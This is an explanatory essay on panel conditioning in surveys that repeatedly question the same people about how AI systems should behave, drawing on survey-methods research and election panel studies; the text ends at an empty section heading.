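# Panel conditioning when the same people are consulted repeatedly on AI norms

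## What panel conditioning is and why it matters for consultations on AI

Panel conditioning occurs when earlier rounds of questioning change people's later answers, or the attitudes behind them. Survey researchers have worried about it since around 1940, when they began interviewing the same voters month after month during an election campaign. The problem also faces any organisation that asks members of the public how AI systems should behave and later returns to the same people to see whether their views have changed.

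Suppose an organisation asks 1,000 people whether an AI system should refuse to help a user read a partner's private messages, and 60% say it should. A year later it asks the same people the same question. This time 700 answer, and 67% of them say the system should refuse. If the organisation is writing rules for the system, it might tighten them because the public appears to have become stricter.

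An AI norm item is a question like this one, about how an AI system should behave or what people should allow it to do. A round is one occasion on which the organisation asks people its questions; survey researchers usually call it a "wave". Apart from chance, three things could have caused the seven-point rise between the two rounds.

One is period change, which would have occurred in the population even if the organisation had never questioned anyone before. A year of news stories about stalkers who use AI might have made people stricter, including those who have never heard of the consultation.

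The rise could also come from the 300 people who did not return. Attrition, the loss of participants between rounds, is often heavy. *Longitudinal Surveys* (Hillygus and Snell, 2015), a review of the field, reports that the 2008–2009 panel of the American National Election Study lost 36% of its respondents in less than a year of monthly interviews. It also reports that people who care about a survey's topic are less likely to drop out. If people with a strong interest in AI tend to favour refusal, the 700 who stayed would have been stricter than the full 1,000 from the start, and the percentage would rise even if nobody changed their mind. The selection difference is the gap between the answers that those who stay and the whole original sample would give without conditioning.

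Struminskaya and Bosnjak's *Panel Conditioning* defines panel conditioning by comparing the answers that experienced respondents give with the answers the same people would have given if they were taking part for the first time. Researchers can't observe the second set of answers because these respondents have already taken part, so every estimate of conditioning has to use other people as a stand-in.

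The figure of 67% could result from any mixture of period change, attrition and conditioning, but only period change would justify concluding that public values have moved. The public could even have become more lenient, if attrition and conditioning raised the figure by more than the change in opinion lowered it.

### Ways of asking again

The 1,000 people in the example form a panel, a group that an organisation questions in more than one round. The word causes confusion because the survey industry also uses "online panel" for a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys, usually for pay, such as the one YouGov maintains. A study that draws on such a pool may question each person only once, in which case its participants are not a panel in the sense used here.

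Hillygus and Snell point out that people recruited from the pools may arrive already conditioned, because they have taken earlier surveys on related topics. If an organisation recruits its 1,000 participants this way, some may have answered another organisation's questionnaire about AI the month before.

The main alternative to a panel is a repeated cross-section, in which the organisation recruits new people for every round. In the second year, it would question a different 1,000 people from the same population. The organisation's first round could not have conditioned them, and nobody could drop out between rounds. New samples also include people who have recently joined the population, such as those who have just turned eighteen, whom a panel recruited a year earlier would miss.

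Mixed designs include both returning participants, who have answered in at least one earlier round, and fresh participants, who are answering for the first time. The simplest mixed design adds a refreshment sample to a panel. Alongside the 700 returning participants, the organisation would question, say, 500 fresh ones from the same population, using the same questionnaire in the same weeks. Because both groups answer at the same time, news and events cannot explain a gap between their answers. Chance, attrition and conditioning still can, and Hillygus and Snell warn that attrition and conditioning are difficult to tell apart even with a refreshment sample.

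A rotating panel is designed to mix new and returning respondents by replacing part of the sample on a fixed schedule. Cantwell, in *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys*, describes rotation as a compromise between keeping the whole sample and drawing an independent one each round. The US General Social Survey used this design for several rounds from 2006, after decades of drawing a new sample for each round. Halpern-Manners (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, studied the groups that joined in 2006 and 2008. The survey asked members of these groups for up to three interviews, two years apart.

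If the organisation in the example replaced a third of its participants every year, from the third year on it would always have one group answering for the first time, one for the second and one for the third. A participant's tenure is the number of rounds they have answered, including the current one. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* records that in the 2024 post-election round of an Austrian election panel, some respondents had taken part in as many as 23 rounds, while others had joined only recently. When groups with different tenures give systematically different estimates in the same round, survey statisticians call this rotation group bias.

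Panel conditioning has several names, which can make the literature on it hard to search. Halpern-Manners lists "time-in-survey effects", "mere measurement effects" and "question-behavior effects" as synonyms, and Hillygus and Snell add "time-in-sample bias".

### Changed attitudes and changed reports

Suppose two participants switch from "should not refuse" to "should refuse" between rounds. One kept thinking about the question after the first interview, argued about it with a friend, and now believes the system should refuse. The other has not thought about it since, but remembers that "should not refuse" led to a page of follow-up questions, and picks the other answer to finish sooner. Earlier questioning changed both participants' answers, but only the first participant's attitude.

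Hillygus and Snell call the first kind of conditioning "conditioning change in true status" and the second "conditioned reporting". The first kind can change behaviour as well as opinions. Hillygus and Snell cite Battaglia, Zell and Ching (1996), who found that asking mothers about their children's immunisation led to higher vaccination rates afterwards. Pew Research Center (2021) found possible traces of both kinds in its own American panel. People were slightly more likely to register to vote soon after joining, which is a change in behaviour. In three of six analyses, members also reported less media use and discussion, which Pew regards as a possible change in reporting. Overall, Pew judged the effects on attitudes and behaviour to be minimal.

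People who have seen a question before may answer it more accurately the second time, because they understand it better or because they trust the interviewer more and speak more frankly. NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, notes that conditioning can improve the accuracy of estimates when respondents have had time to think about the topic. But if the second round measures opinion more accurately than the first, the two figures are not comparable for tracking a trend, because part of the difference between them comes from the improved accuracy.

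The two kinds of conditioning should be handled differently. Changes in how people report their views are measurement error, and the organisation can reduce them through the questionnaire, for instance by attaching the same number of follow-up questions to every answer. Where that fails, it should try to remove the error from the estimate.

Redesigning the answer options will not undo a changed attitude, and it is not clear that anyone should want to undo it. The participant who argued with a friend holds a real opinion, perhaps a better considered one than before. But it would be a mistake to attribute the same change to millions of people whom nobody has questioned. The organisation therefore has to decide whether it wants the opinion of the public as it is or of people who have had a reason to think about the matter.

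Changed attitudes are hard to tell apart from changed reports, and harder for AI norm items than for many other survey questions. A researcher who suspects that parents are misreporting vaccinations can look for medical records, but there is no record of what a person really thinks an AI system should refuse to do. In principle, a study could separate the two by testing each mechanism directly, but Hillygus and Snell found that such studies are rare.

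### The early history

The encyclopedia article *Panel Studies* traces the practice of questioning the same people repeatedly to Stuart Rice, who followed the candidate preferences of sociology students at Dartmouth College during the 1924 presidential campaign. In 1938 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and Marjorie Fiske published the first systematic account of the technique. Two years later, Lazarsfeld asked whether repeated interviews would in themselves influence a respondent's opinions, and called this a "big problem yet unsolved." He distinguished issues that already concerned a respondent from those that did not. Most people are probably not already concerned with how an AI system should handle one particular kind of request.

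Lazarsfeld's own election study of 1940 included a test for panel conditioning. *H επιλογή του πολίτη* (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, 2025), the Greek edition of the 1944 book *The People's Choice*, describes how interviewers visited every fourth house in Erie County, Ohio, in May and questioned about 3,000 people. From these, the researchers formed four matched groups of 600. One group, the panel, was interviewed every month until November. The other three were controls, and each was interviewed only once more, in July, August or October.

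If repeated interviews were changing opinions, the panel's answers should have drifted away from those of the control groups. But everyone in the control groups had already answered in May, so in October the researchers were comparing people on their sixth interview with people on their second. This comparison can show the effect of the additional interviews, but any effect of the first would be present in both groups and cancel out.

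In 1948 Leo Crespi discussed panel conditioning in opinion polling in general, calling it the "interview effect". He considered that an interview might clarify a person's opinions, and that people who remembered an earlier answer might stick to it to avoid seeming fickle.

In *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012) thought that their colleagues worried too little about panel conditioning. They observed that social scientists usually assume that measuring people does not change them. If that assumption is false, researchers may be wrong about whether a change occurred, how large it was and which people it affected. Hillygus and Snell, however, cite several studies that found little or no conditioning, as well as an objection by Mann (2005) to the methods behind much of the evidence for it. They conclude that conditioning can certainly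 occur, but that research has not yet established when to expect it.

### Why organisations use panels anyway

The strongest reason to return to the same people is that separate samples cannot show who changed. In the 1940 study, 42% of panel members who named a party in October intended to vote Democratic, and 41% of those who voted in November did so. Lazarsfeld and colleagues matched each person's two answers and found that 13% of the 483 people compared did something other than what they had said in October. Because these changes largely cancelled out, two polls of different people would have suggested that almost nothing had happened.

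The same could be true of a consultation on AI. A rise of seven points might mean that 7% of participants became stricter and nobody became more lenient. It might also mean that 20% became stricter and 13% more lenient, in which case a rule-writer should probably conclude that many people have no settled view. That conclusion needs some caution, because people also give different answers to the same question when they are inattentive or the question is vague. Hillygus and Snell cite Achen's (1975) reanalysis of early American election panels, which attributed much of the apparent instability in voters' preferences to unreliable questions.

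Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020) note in *Longitudinal Surveys* that panels also measure the size of a change more precisely than separate samples do. With two separate samples, the random errors from who was selected in each round add up. With a panel, many of those errors are the same in both rounds and cancel out when one estimate is subtracted from the other. If V is the sampling variance of the estimate in one round and r is the correlation between a person's answers in the two rounds, the variance of the estimated change is roughly 2V with separate samples and 2V(1 − r) with a panel.

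In the example, with 1,000 people in each round and shares of 60% and 67%, separate samples would give a margin of error of about 4.2 points on the change. If r were 0.6 and everyone returned, a panel would reduce the margin to about 2.7 points. Separate samples would need about 2,500 people per round to match that. Even if only 700 people returned and the organisation compared only their answers, the margin would be about 3.2 points. A panel often saves money and time as well, because the organisation has to find and recruit participants only once.

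The margin of error does not account for conditioning. Suppose public opinion has not changed, but taking part in the first round made participants three points stricter. This effect could not arise with separate samples. With the full panel, the three points would exceed the margin of 2.7, and the organisation would find a statistically significant shift in public values that its own questionnaire had produced. Because the panel's estimates are more precise, a smaller conditioning effect is enough to be mistaken for a real change in opinion.

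Pforr and Schröder (2016), in *Why Panel Surveys?*, a guideline from the German social science institute GESIS, advise against panels for anyone who only wants to follow a trend. They argue that panel data then bring no analytical gain and add the risks of attrition and conditioning. The claim of no gain goes too far, because a panel can improve precision by more than doubling the sample would. Their advice is still sound when the bias might be as large as the change the organisation hopes to detect, which an organisation consulting on AI norms can seldom rule out in advance. Fresh samples are the safer choice if it needs to know only whether the public has become stricter. To learn who changed their minds as well, it has to keep a panel, and should pay for enough fresh participants in each round to compare with the panel.

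## How earlier rounds change later answers

Psychologists often divide answering a survey question into four steps. In Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski's 2000 model, a respondent works out what the question means (comprehension), searches memory for anything relevant (retrieval), forms an opinion from what comes to mind (judgement) and picks the option that fits it best (response). People sometimes go back a step or skip one.

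Suppose the organisation now presents the question about a partner's private messages as a statement, "An AI system should refuse to help a user read a partner's private messages", and asks participants to rate their agreement from 0 to 10, with a "don't know" option. One participant, Ruth, has never thought about the matter. She first has to decide whether "help" includes explaining how phone backups work. Then she remembers a news story about a stalker, and a friend who discovered an affair by looking at a phone. She leans slightly towards refusal and chooses 6.

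A year later Ruth sees the same statement. A chapter Rettig wrote with Annelies Blom in *Respondent and Response Behavior in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig, 2022) shows how the first round can affect each step. Ruth may recognise the statement as she reads it. When she searches her memory, she may recall her earlier answer of 6 as well as the stalker and the friend. She may then compare her present view with that answer, or reuse it without forming a new judgement. The first round can also affect the final step, because Ruth now knows what comes after each answer and has some idea of who is asking. *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* (Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas, 2024) adds a stage between the rounds, in which respondents think the topic over.

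### Learning

People learn about a survey's procedure by taking it. *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of respondents who learn to report their spending without rounding it, as the researchers intended. People also learn about the topic and what the words in the question mean.

Many AI norm items contain words without a settled meaning. In the first round, Ruth might take "refuse" to mean that the system ends the conversation, which seems harsh to her. A later item in the same questionnaire describes a system that withholds instructions but offers to talk about the user's worries. The next year, she takes "refuse" to mean this and answers 8. She is now answering a different question, though her view of what the system should do has not changed.

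She could also learn something from the questionnaire that changes her mind, such as the existence of software that copies messages to another phone without the owner noticing. Whether such learning moves the panel's average, and in which direction, depends on which facts participants learn. An organisation that briefs participants before questioning them should expect more learning than one that only asks questions, and a one-sided briefing could push most of the panel the same way.

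Learning can also lead people who had no opinion to form one. Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions*, found that novices answered "don't know" significantly more often than experienced respondents. Among people who gave an opinion, there was no systematic difference between the two groups' preferences. Even so, a fall in "don't know" answers can look like a shift in values. Suppose 10% of participants say "don't know" in the first round and 4% in the second, and those with an opinion split 60 to 40 in favour of refusal both times. Support for refusal rises from 54% to 57.6% of all participants, although the balance of opinion is the same.

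The learning probably does not spread far beyond the topic. Cornesse and colleagues randomly assigned seven eighths of a German panel to receive 16 additional weekly surveys about the COVID-19 pandemic, while the rest received only their usual survey every two months. They found effects only on questions directly related to the extra surveys. But everyone in the experiment had already been invited to at least ten regular rounds, so it could detect only the effects of further questioning.

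### Reflection

Sturgis, Allum and Brunton-Smith (2009), in *Attitudes over time*, proposed the cognitive stimulus hypothesis, which holds that being questioned makes people think, talk and read about the topic, and that this changes or strengthens their attitudes. Many people form an opinion on the spot when they first meet a question. According to Pennay and colleagues, they may then discuss the issue with friends or family, think about it privately, or pay closer attention to news about it. By the second round they have an opinion with reasons behind it.

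If the hypothesis is right, answers should become more valid, that is, closer to the underlying attitude. They should also vary less from round to round, and fewer people should say "don't know". Ruth's 6 was close to a guess, and on another day she might have chosen 4 or 7. Suppose she then argues about the question with her brother and concludes that reading a partner's messages is wrong whatever the reason. After that she would answer 9 on any day. She would also become stricter about related items, such as whether an AI system should help an employer read staff members' private messages, because she would apply one principle to all of them.

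A scale becomes more internally consistent when people's answers to its items fit together more closely. *Panel conditioning and scale reliability*, an earlier paper, examined this effect in political attitudes using the British Household Panel Study. It contrasted the effect with the general consensus that conditioning has at most a negligible influence on the share of people choosing each answer.

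Both could be true, because reflection can lead people to different conclusions. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 participants had no real opinion in the first round and chose 5. After thinking about it, 200 of them settle on 2 and 200 on 8. The average stays the same, although 400 people have changed their answers. But if most of the news that year is about stalkers, 300 might settle on 8 and only 100 on 2. The panel's average then rises by 0.6 points. People who had never answered the questionnaire would have seen the same news, but fewer of them would have followed it closely.

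The hypothesis is plausible, but tests of it have given mixed results. Pennay and colleagues found little support for it in an Australian panel.

### Remembering an earlier answer

Consistency pressure, by contrast, depends on people remembering their earlier answers, or believing that they do. Rettig distinguishes two forms. In "memory satisficing", a person repeats the old answer to save effort. In "memory consistency", they use it as the starting point for a new one. Ruth might think, "I said 6 last year and I feel a bit more strongly now", and choose 7. If she hadn't remembered the 6, she would have chosen 9.

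People remember their survey answers well after a few minutes but poorly after months. In a 1990 Dutch study, van Meurs and Saris found that about 70% of respondents could repeat an answer after roughly nine minutes, and about 40% after two weeks. Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023), in *Memory Effects*, ran a similar test in the German Internet Panel. They began a questionnaire with two questions about the environment, each answered on an 11-point scale. After about 20 minutes of other questions, they asked people whether they remembered their answers, what they were and how sure they were of them. In 61% of cases, people picked the same point on the scale as before.

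Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, asked 3,809 members of that panel the same follow-up questions four months after their original answers. By then, people claimed to remember their answers in 31% of cases and picked the right point in 29%.

Even these percentages exaggerate the role of memory. Someone whose opinion has not changed can pick the same point without remembering it, and others will pick it by chance. Van Meurs and Saris proposed correcting for this by comparing people who claim to remember with people who do not. After four months, the first group was right in 34% of cases and the second in 27%. If memory explains the seven-point difference, and people claimed to remember in only 31% of cases, then memory accounts for about 2% of all answers. The true figure could be lower, since people who claim to remember may have steadier opinions.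 Rettig and Struminskaya conclude that memory is unlikely to cause much error after four months or longer.

Some of their findings are less reassuring for AI norm items, most of which are attitude questions. People claimed to remember their answers to attitude questions in 38% of cases, compared with 22% for questions about behaviour. They also remembered answers to attitude questions better when they had chosen an end of the scale, so a participant who chose 10 would be more likely than Ruth to remember that answer. People who claimed to remember were slightly more likely than the others to be wrong by five points or more. A false memory could influence a later answer just as a correct one could, and the 2% figure leaves this out.

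However, people who remember an earlier answer do not always use it. Rettig and Struminskaya cite an experiment by McKelvie (1992), who encouraged some people to repeat their earlier answers and discouraged others from relying on them. After 17 to 25 days, these instructions made almost no difference to how closely people's new answers matched their earlier ones. They also cite Jaspers and colleagues (2009), who asked people to recall their attitudes from more than ten years before and found that they adjusted their recollections to fit their present views. For example, those who had become more favourable towards homosexuality tended to report that they had been more favourable all along. Over such a long interval, a participant could change their mind and still believe they were being consistent.

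Word-for-word repetition is probably a minor problem in a yearly consultation, but it deserves more concern when rounds are only days or weeks apart.

### Experiments that ask the same question twice

Studies of recall measure what people could repeat, but testing whether an earlier answer holds back a later one requires giving people a reason to change their minds. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, did this with 13,163 US adults. In one of their six experiments, they told some participants that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget, which tends to increase support for it. They randomly assigned participants to give their opinion either only at the end or both before and after this point. If people hold on to their first answer, the information should seem less persuasive among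 those who answered twice.

Each experiment ran in three samples, which gave 18 comparisons. The measured effect was smaller with repeated questions in 16 of them, and on average it shrank by about 20% (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 29%). An influential earlier study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found no significant difference, but its combined samples were about a tenth of the size.

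It is less certain that consistency pressure caused the shrinkage. In the three experiments that repeated exactly the same question, Jordan and colleagues also asked participants whether their opinion had changed. The effect shrank by 54% among people who correctly reported whether it had, but by only 2% among the others. Consistency pressure would produce this pattern, because people can't deliberately stick to an answer they have forgotten. But Jordan and colleagues warn that the comparison may be misleading, because the treatment influenced who reported correctly.

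Two other results fit the explanation badly. Half of the people who changed their answer said their opinion had stayed the same, so they can't have felt much pressure to match their first answer. Putting more questions between the two measurements also, if anything, slightly increased the shrinkage, whereas fading memories should have reduced it. But the intervals in these surveys were all short, so the 20% figure may not apply to rounds a year apart.

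Despite the bias, Jordan and colleagues recommend asking twice in most survey experiments, because doing so cut the standard errors by about half. An organisation tracking AI norms faces a similar trade-off between bias and precision, but its bias could be larger because participants have months to learn and reflect between rounds.

### A hidden change and a false one

Suppose a scandal about spying apps breaks just after the first round, and the share of the public who favour refusal rises from 60% to 67%. The organisation consults its panel again after two weeks. Two fifths of the participants repeat their old answers, whatever they now think, and the rest answer as they would have done without the first round. If the repeaters' opinions have moved as much as the others', the panel's figure rises only to 64.2%, so consistency pressure has hidden 2.8 points of the real 7-point rise.

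A year later the organisation asks again. Public opinion has not changed since the scandal, but the participants have forgotten their old answers and now report what they think. The figure rises 2.8 points to 67%, and the organisation may look for a cause in that year's news.

A false change can also arise when people adjust one answer to be consistent with another. Suppose the first questionnaire asks about the partner's messages and only afterwards whether AI systems should ever help anyone invade another person's privacy. Ruth answers 6 to the first question and firmly says no to the second. In the next round, she remembers her stand on privacy and answers 9 on the messages to be consistent with it. If many participants do this, the panel's answers on that item become stricter even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy. Fresh participants, who see the items in the original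 order, would still answer as Ruth did the first time.

Repetition also makes a panel look more precise than it is. Rettig notes that repetition leads researchers to underestimate change and overestimate the reliability of their questions. The margin of error on a change shrinks as the correlation between people's answers in the two rounds rises. If repeated answers raised that correlation from 0.6 to 0.7, the margin on a change from 60% to 67% among 1,000 people would fall from 2.7 points to 2.3, even though the estimate of the change had become worse.

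### Who is affected

A round of questions will not affect everyone equally. Bergmann and Barth (2018) attribute the differences to how strong people's existing attitudes are and how motivated they are to answer well. Cornesse and colleagues cite this theoretical framework in connection with attitude questions.

Bergmann and Barth treat memory as a network in which the things a person knows about, such as chatbots, jealousy and phone passwords, are linked to one another and to good or bad feelings. A survey question activates part of this network. Repeated activation should make an attitude come to mind faster, contain fewer conflicting feelings and become more extreme. They regard this as largely automatic, so it could happen even to someone who never discusses the survey or reads about its topic.

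People who have thought least about the topic should change most. A participant who works in a shelter for abused partners might answer 10 in every round, while Ruth's answer could change a lot. For the same reason, the first round should have more effect than the fifth. Rounds close together should have more effect than rounds far apart, because the attitude is still fresh when the next question activates it. In Bergmann and Barth's own test on undecided German voters, the results mostly fitted the prediction about weak attitudes.

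If attitudes become more extreme over repeated rounds, as predicted, the average can shift even when nobody changes sides. Suppose 60% of participants start at 6 and 40% at 4, and after several rounds they have moved to 8 and 2. The average rises from 5.2 to 5.6, but the share above the midpoint stays at 60%. One organisation could use these answers to report that participants had become stricter, and another to report that they had not changed.

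Bergmann and Barth use motivation to explain why experience improves some people's answers and worsens others'. They draw on satisficing, the idea that people take shortcuts when a question is hard, when they are less able to answer it, or when they don't much care. Stronger attitudes make a repeated question easier to answer, but repetition can also bore people. After five rounds, someone who considers AI important may be answering more carefully than before, while someone who takes part for the payment may be answering less carefully.

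This theory is flexible enough to fit almost any result. If a panel shows no conditioning, a researcher can suppose that attitudes were strong to begin with, or that boredom cancelled out the benefit of practice. An organisation can guard against this by measuring attitude strength in the first round, for instance by asking people how sure they are or recording how long they take to answer. It can then predict, before the next round, whose answers will change.

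### Changes in reporting alone

Some participants change their answers even though their views on AI haven't changed. Bored participants may choose the first acceptable option, agree with every statement, or say "don't know" when they do have an opinion. Others avoid answers that led to follow-up questions. For example, if every rating above 5 opened a box asking for reasons, a participant might start choosing 5 or lower.

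Familiarity can also make people franker. A participant who privately thinks that checking a partner's phone is sometimes justified might choose 9 in the first round, for fear of looking bad, and 4 in the third, after seeing that nobody minds. Yan and Eckman (2012), in *Panel Conditioning: Change in True Value versus Change in Self-Report*, measured how much such a gain in accuracy distorts a trend by comparing survey answers with official records of who received a German unemployment benefit. In a group of 1,547 households drawn from lists of recipients, the survey understated receipt by 5.4 percentage points in the first round and by 3.1 in the second. Because reporting had become more honest, the survey showed receipt falling by only 7.1 points between the two rounds, compared with 9.4 in the records.

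Other people may become more anxious to look good. Pennay and colleagues expected trust to reduce this tendency in their panel, but found a small increase across 13 items. They suggest that members may have come to feel that they belonged to the panel. Experiments on sensitive behaviour have also produced conflicting results. Cornesse and colleagues cite one in which repeated questions made people more willing to report drunk driving and minor theft, and another in which earlier questions made them less likely to report using alcohol and drugs. The direction is even harder to predict for AI norm items, because participants may not agree on which answer is respectable.

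### What each mechanism predicts

The table compares how each mechanism should change returning participants' answers. Researchers have proposed the changes listed for reflection and consistency pressure, except for some of those in the spread of answers and in "don't know" answers. Most of the others are inferences from how the mechanism works, and nobody has established them as general findings.

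| Mechanism | Average | Spread of answers | "Don't know" | Correlation between rounds | Internal consistency of scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Moves towards whatever the new facts support | Narrower if people had read the question differently | Fewer | Higher once people have learned | Higher |
| Reflection | Either direction, or no change | Wider | Fewer | Higher after the second round | Higher |
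| Consistency pressure | Stays near the earlier figure, or moves to fit other answers | Little change | Little change | Higher from the first repetition | Higher if people fit answers to one another |
| Less effort | Moves towards the easiest option | Often narrower | More | Lower if people answer carelessly | Higher or lower |
| Avoiding follow-up questions | Moves away from options that lead to them | Depends on the options | More if this skips them | Lower at first | Lower if only some items have them |
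| Greater trust | Moves away from the respectable answer | Usually wider | Fewer | Lower at first | Higher |
| Stronger wish to look good | Moves towards the respectable answer | Usually narrower | Unclear | Lower at first | Higher or lower |

Most consultations would publish the average answer, but it is the least useful figure for telling the mechanisms apart, because almost any of them could raise or lower it. A fall in "don't know" answers suggests that participants haven't just stopped making an effort, but it fits learning, reflection and greater trust equally well.

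Comparing the correlations between rounds offers the best chance of distinguishing reflection from consistency pressure. If people reflect after the first round, many will change their answers in the second and then settle, so their second and third answers should resemble each other more than their first and second do. If people are repeating answers from memory, the resemblance should be strong from the start and weaken over longer gaps. Real changes of opinion also build up over longer gaps, so the comparison works best when the intervals are equal and the same people answer every round. It needs at least three rounds because two rounds give only one correlation.

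## What election panels have found

Much of the early evidence on panel conditioning concerns turnout because, unlike opinions, it can be checked outside the survey. In some countries researchers can look up who voted, so they can test whether an interview before an election changed turnout without relying on what people say they did.

### Whether an interview makes people vote

Granberg and Holmberg (1992), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Election Studies*, cite a comparison of surveys about the 1964 US presidential election that Aage Clausen published in 1968. Turnout was 77.7% among people the Survey Research Center had interviewed before the election, and 71.2% and 72% in two other surveys whose respondents had not had a pre-election interview. On these numbers, the interview brought out about one in five of the people who would otherwise not have voted.

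The six-point gap is weak evidence by itself, because different surveys may reach different kinds of people. Someone who tells an interviewer in October that they mean to vote may also be reluctant to admit in November that they didn't. Self-reported turnout would then rise even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

Kraut and McConahay (1973) avoided both problems in a US primary election. They chose at random whom to interview, then used precinct records to see who had voted. The interview more than doubled the chance of voting. Turnout can rise that much only where fewer than half of people would have voted anyway, so the result is a poor guide to how many extra voters an interview would produce in a general election.

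The Swedish National Election Studies provide a longer series. Researchers randomly assign half of each sample to be interviewed before the election and half afterwards, then check turnout for both halves. Granberg and Holmberg found that the pre-election interview led roughly a fifth of the people who would not have voted to vote, about the same relative effect as Clausen's. In a country with high turnout, this is a very small increase, 1.6 points if 92% of people would have voted anyway.

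Their comparison left out people whom interviewers should have seen before the election but reached only afterwards. People who are hard to reach probably vote less, so dropping them from one half of the sample could inflate the effect. To balance this, they also left out people who had agreed only to a shortened interview, and report that including everyone would not have changed the results significantly.

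Persson (2014), in *Does Survey Participation Increase Voter Turnout?*, extended the Swedish analysis to 14 elections between 1960 and 2010 and again found that taking part in a survey increased turnout. The effect was larger among people who were unlikely to vote and could last several years. If conditioning of attitudes lasts as long, an organisation can't count on a year's gap between rounds to remove it.

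Mann's *Unintentional voter mobilization* reports three large field experiments in Maryland, New York and Pennsylvania before the 2002 general election that found no significant effect of pre-election surveys on turnout. Mann considers their size and rigour a reason to stop worrying about such effects. But the Swedish studies also used random assignment, so weak design can't fully explain the positive results. A long interview for a national election study may affect people more than a short poll does, though that is a guess.

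*Why Does the American National Election Study Overestimate Voter Turnout?* (Jackman and Spahn, 2018) provides the most useful estimate of the size of the problem. In 2012 the election study's face-to-face interviews overestimated turnout by at least 13 percentage points. Using data from companies that compile voting records, Jackman and Spahn traced six points to people who falsely said they had voted and four to the survey's difficulty in reaching non-voters. Conditioning accounted for the remaining three points, about a quarter of the error, because being interviewed led some people to vote.

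### Panel members compared with newcomers

No official record exists of people's interest in politics or opinions of a candidate, so researchers compare panel members with people new to the survey. In *Panel Effects in the American National Election Studies*, Bartels (1999) used years in which the study had questioned both a panel and a fresh cross-section. He ran typical regression models on both groups and found that substantial bias was fairly rare, even when the groups had markedly different characteristics. The exceptions were turnout and interest in the campaign, for which he recommended discounting or adjusting the panel data.

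His conclusion is less reassuring for anyone following a trend. A regression model estimates how one thing is related to another, such as age and support for a candidate. If every panel member became five points more favourable to the candidate, that relationship would stay the same but the average would move. Organisations consulting on AI norms mostly publish averages. The comparison also doesn't separate attrition from conditioning, so either could have caused the problems with interest and turnout.

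Clinton (2001), in *Panel Bias from Attrition and Conditioning*, compared the average answers of new and longer-standing members of a panel run by the research firm Knowledge Networks. The firm gave households free internet access and a device for using it through their television, and in return asked them to take a short survey every week. In April 2000, Clinton assigned the same political questionnaire to five groups of 800 members. Four groups had joined about one to ten months earlier, and the fifth had just joined and had never taken one of the firm's surveys. He chose the groups to resemble the US population in age, gender, education and race, and weighted the answers to reduce the effect of attrition.

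Opinions hardly differed. Among newcomers, 31% thought George W. Bush would do a good or very good job as president, compared with 33% of the longest-serving group. For Al Gore, the figure was 33% in both groups. In the four experienced groups, 61% to 64% of people were at least somewhat interested in politics, compared with 60% of newcomers, and 74% to 77% intended to vote, compared with 72% of newcomers.

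In the two longest-serving groups, 52% and 48% said they followed national news every day, compared with 57% of newcomers. Clinton had expected weekly surveys to make people follow the news more closely.

Clinton's study could easily have missed small effects. Between 436 and 692 people answered in each group, so a gap between two groups had to reach about six points to be distinguishable from chance. A three-point effect, like the one on turnout in 2012, would have gone undetected. Only 55% of the newcomers completed the questionnaire, compared with 68% to 87% in the other groups, so those who did may have been unusually keen. As Clinton points out, panel members answered questions on a different topic each week. His study therefore tests the effect of belonging to a panel, and provides little evidence about the effect of asking the same AI norm item every year.

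### Pew's American Trends Panel

Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* evaluates the American Trends Panel, which Pew also uses for its questions about AI. Members receive about two surveys a month. By October 2020, active members who had joined in 2014 had completed an average of 58 surveys. Pew's researchers chose six measures that they thought conditioning was most likely to affect: following government and current affairs, following the news, discussing politics, party identification, voter registration and voting.

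Their experiment covered all of these except voting. In November 2019 they asked the whole panel about news and media, then randomly divided the respondents into two groups. They asked 1,000 people nothing more on the subject for 11 months and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about it. In 2020 they asked both groups some of the original questions again, and asked a cohort of new recruits the same questions.

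Pew panelists who were surveyed more often reported following public affairs less, the opposite of what we would expect if answering questions about the news made people more attentive to it. Among those surveyed often, 50% said they followed government and current affairs "most of the time", compared with 57% of those surveyed less often. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points between groups of this size. Pew found a similar pattern for following the news.

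The two groups of existing members did not differ significantly in how often they discussed politics, but 24% of new recruits said they discussed it nearly every day, compared with 18% of the members whom Pew had spared. Differences in party identification and voter registration were small and not statistically significant for the panel as a whole.

### Are the lower reports more accurate?

Pew thinks the lower figures are probably more accurate. Following the news is respectable, so people may exaggerate how much they do it until they trust the organisation enough to be frank. Members also had little reason to understate it to save time, since Pew rarely asks follow-up questions that depend on particular answers.

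Trust could explain the result for political discussion, where the figure was lower among existing members but did not fall further with repeated questions. It is a poor explanation for the gap between 50% and 57%, because everyone in both groups was already a member, some for more than five years. If trust had made them frank, six extra surveys should have made little difference. The experiment mainly varied how often people answered questions about the news.

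Repetition could have lowered the figure in several ways. Someone who has answered questions about their news habits half a dozen times may realise that they don't follow public affairs "most of the time". Their later answer would then be more accurate, but for reasons unrelated to trust. Another person may be bored and choose a middling option without thinking. A third may have tired of the news and really be following it less. Pew acknowledges that fatigue or a change in behaviour could be responsible, but considers both less likely.

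The claim of greater accuracy is plausible but untested, because there was no outside measure such as a quiz about recent events that the extra surveys hadn't mentioned. Lower scores in the group asked more often would have meant that its members had probably been following the news less. Equal scores would have suggested that only their reporting had changed, but wouldn't have shown whether they had become franker or more careless.

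Pew's conclusion that conditioning adds little error to its estimates depends partly on counting the decline as an improvement. Even if the decline is an improvement, it would still distort a trend, as more honest answers did in the German survey of unemployment benefit.

### Older and newer recruits

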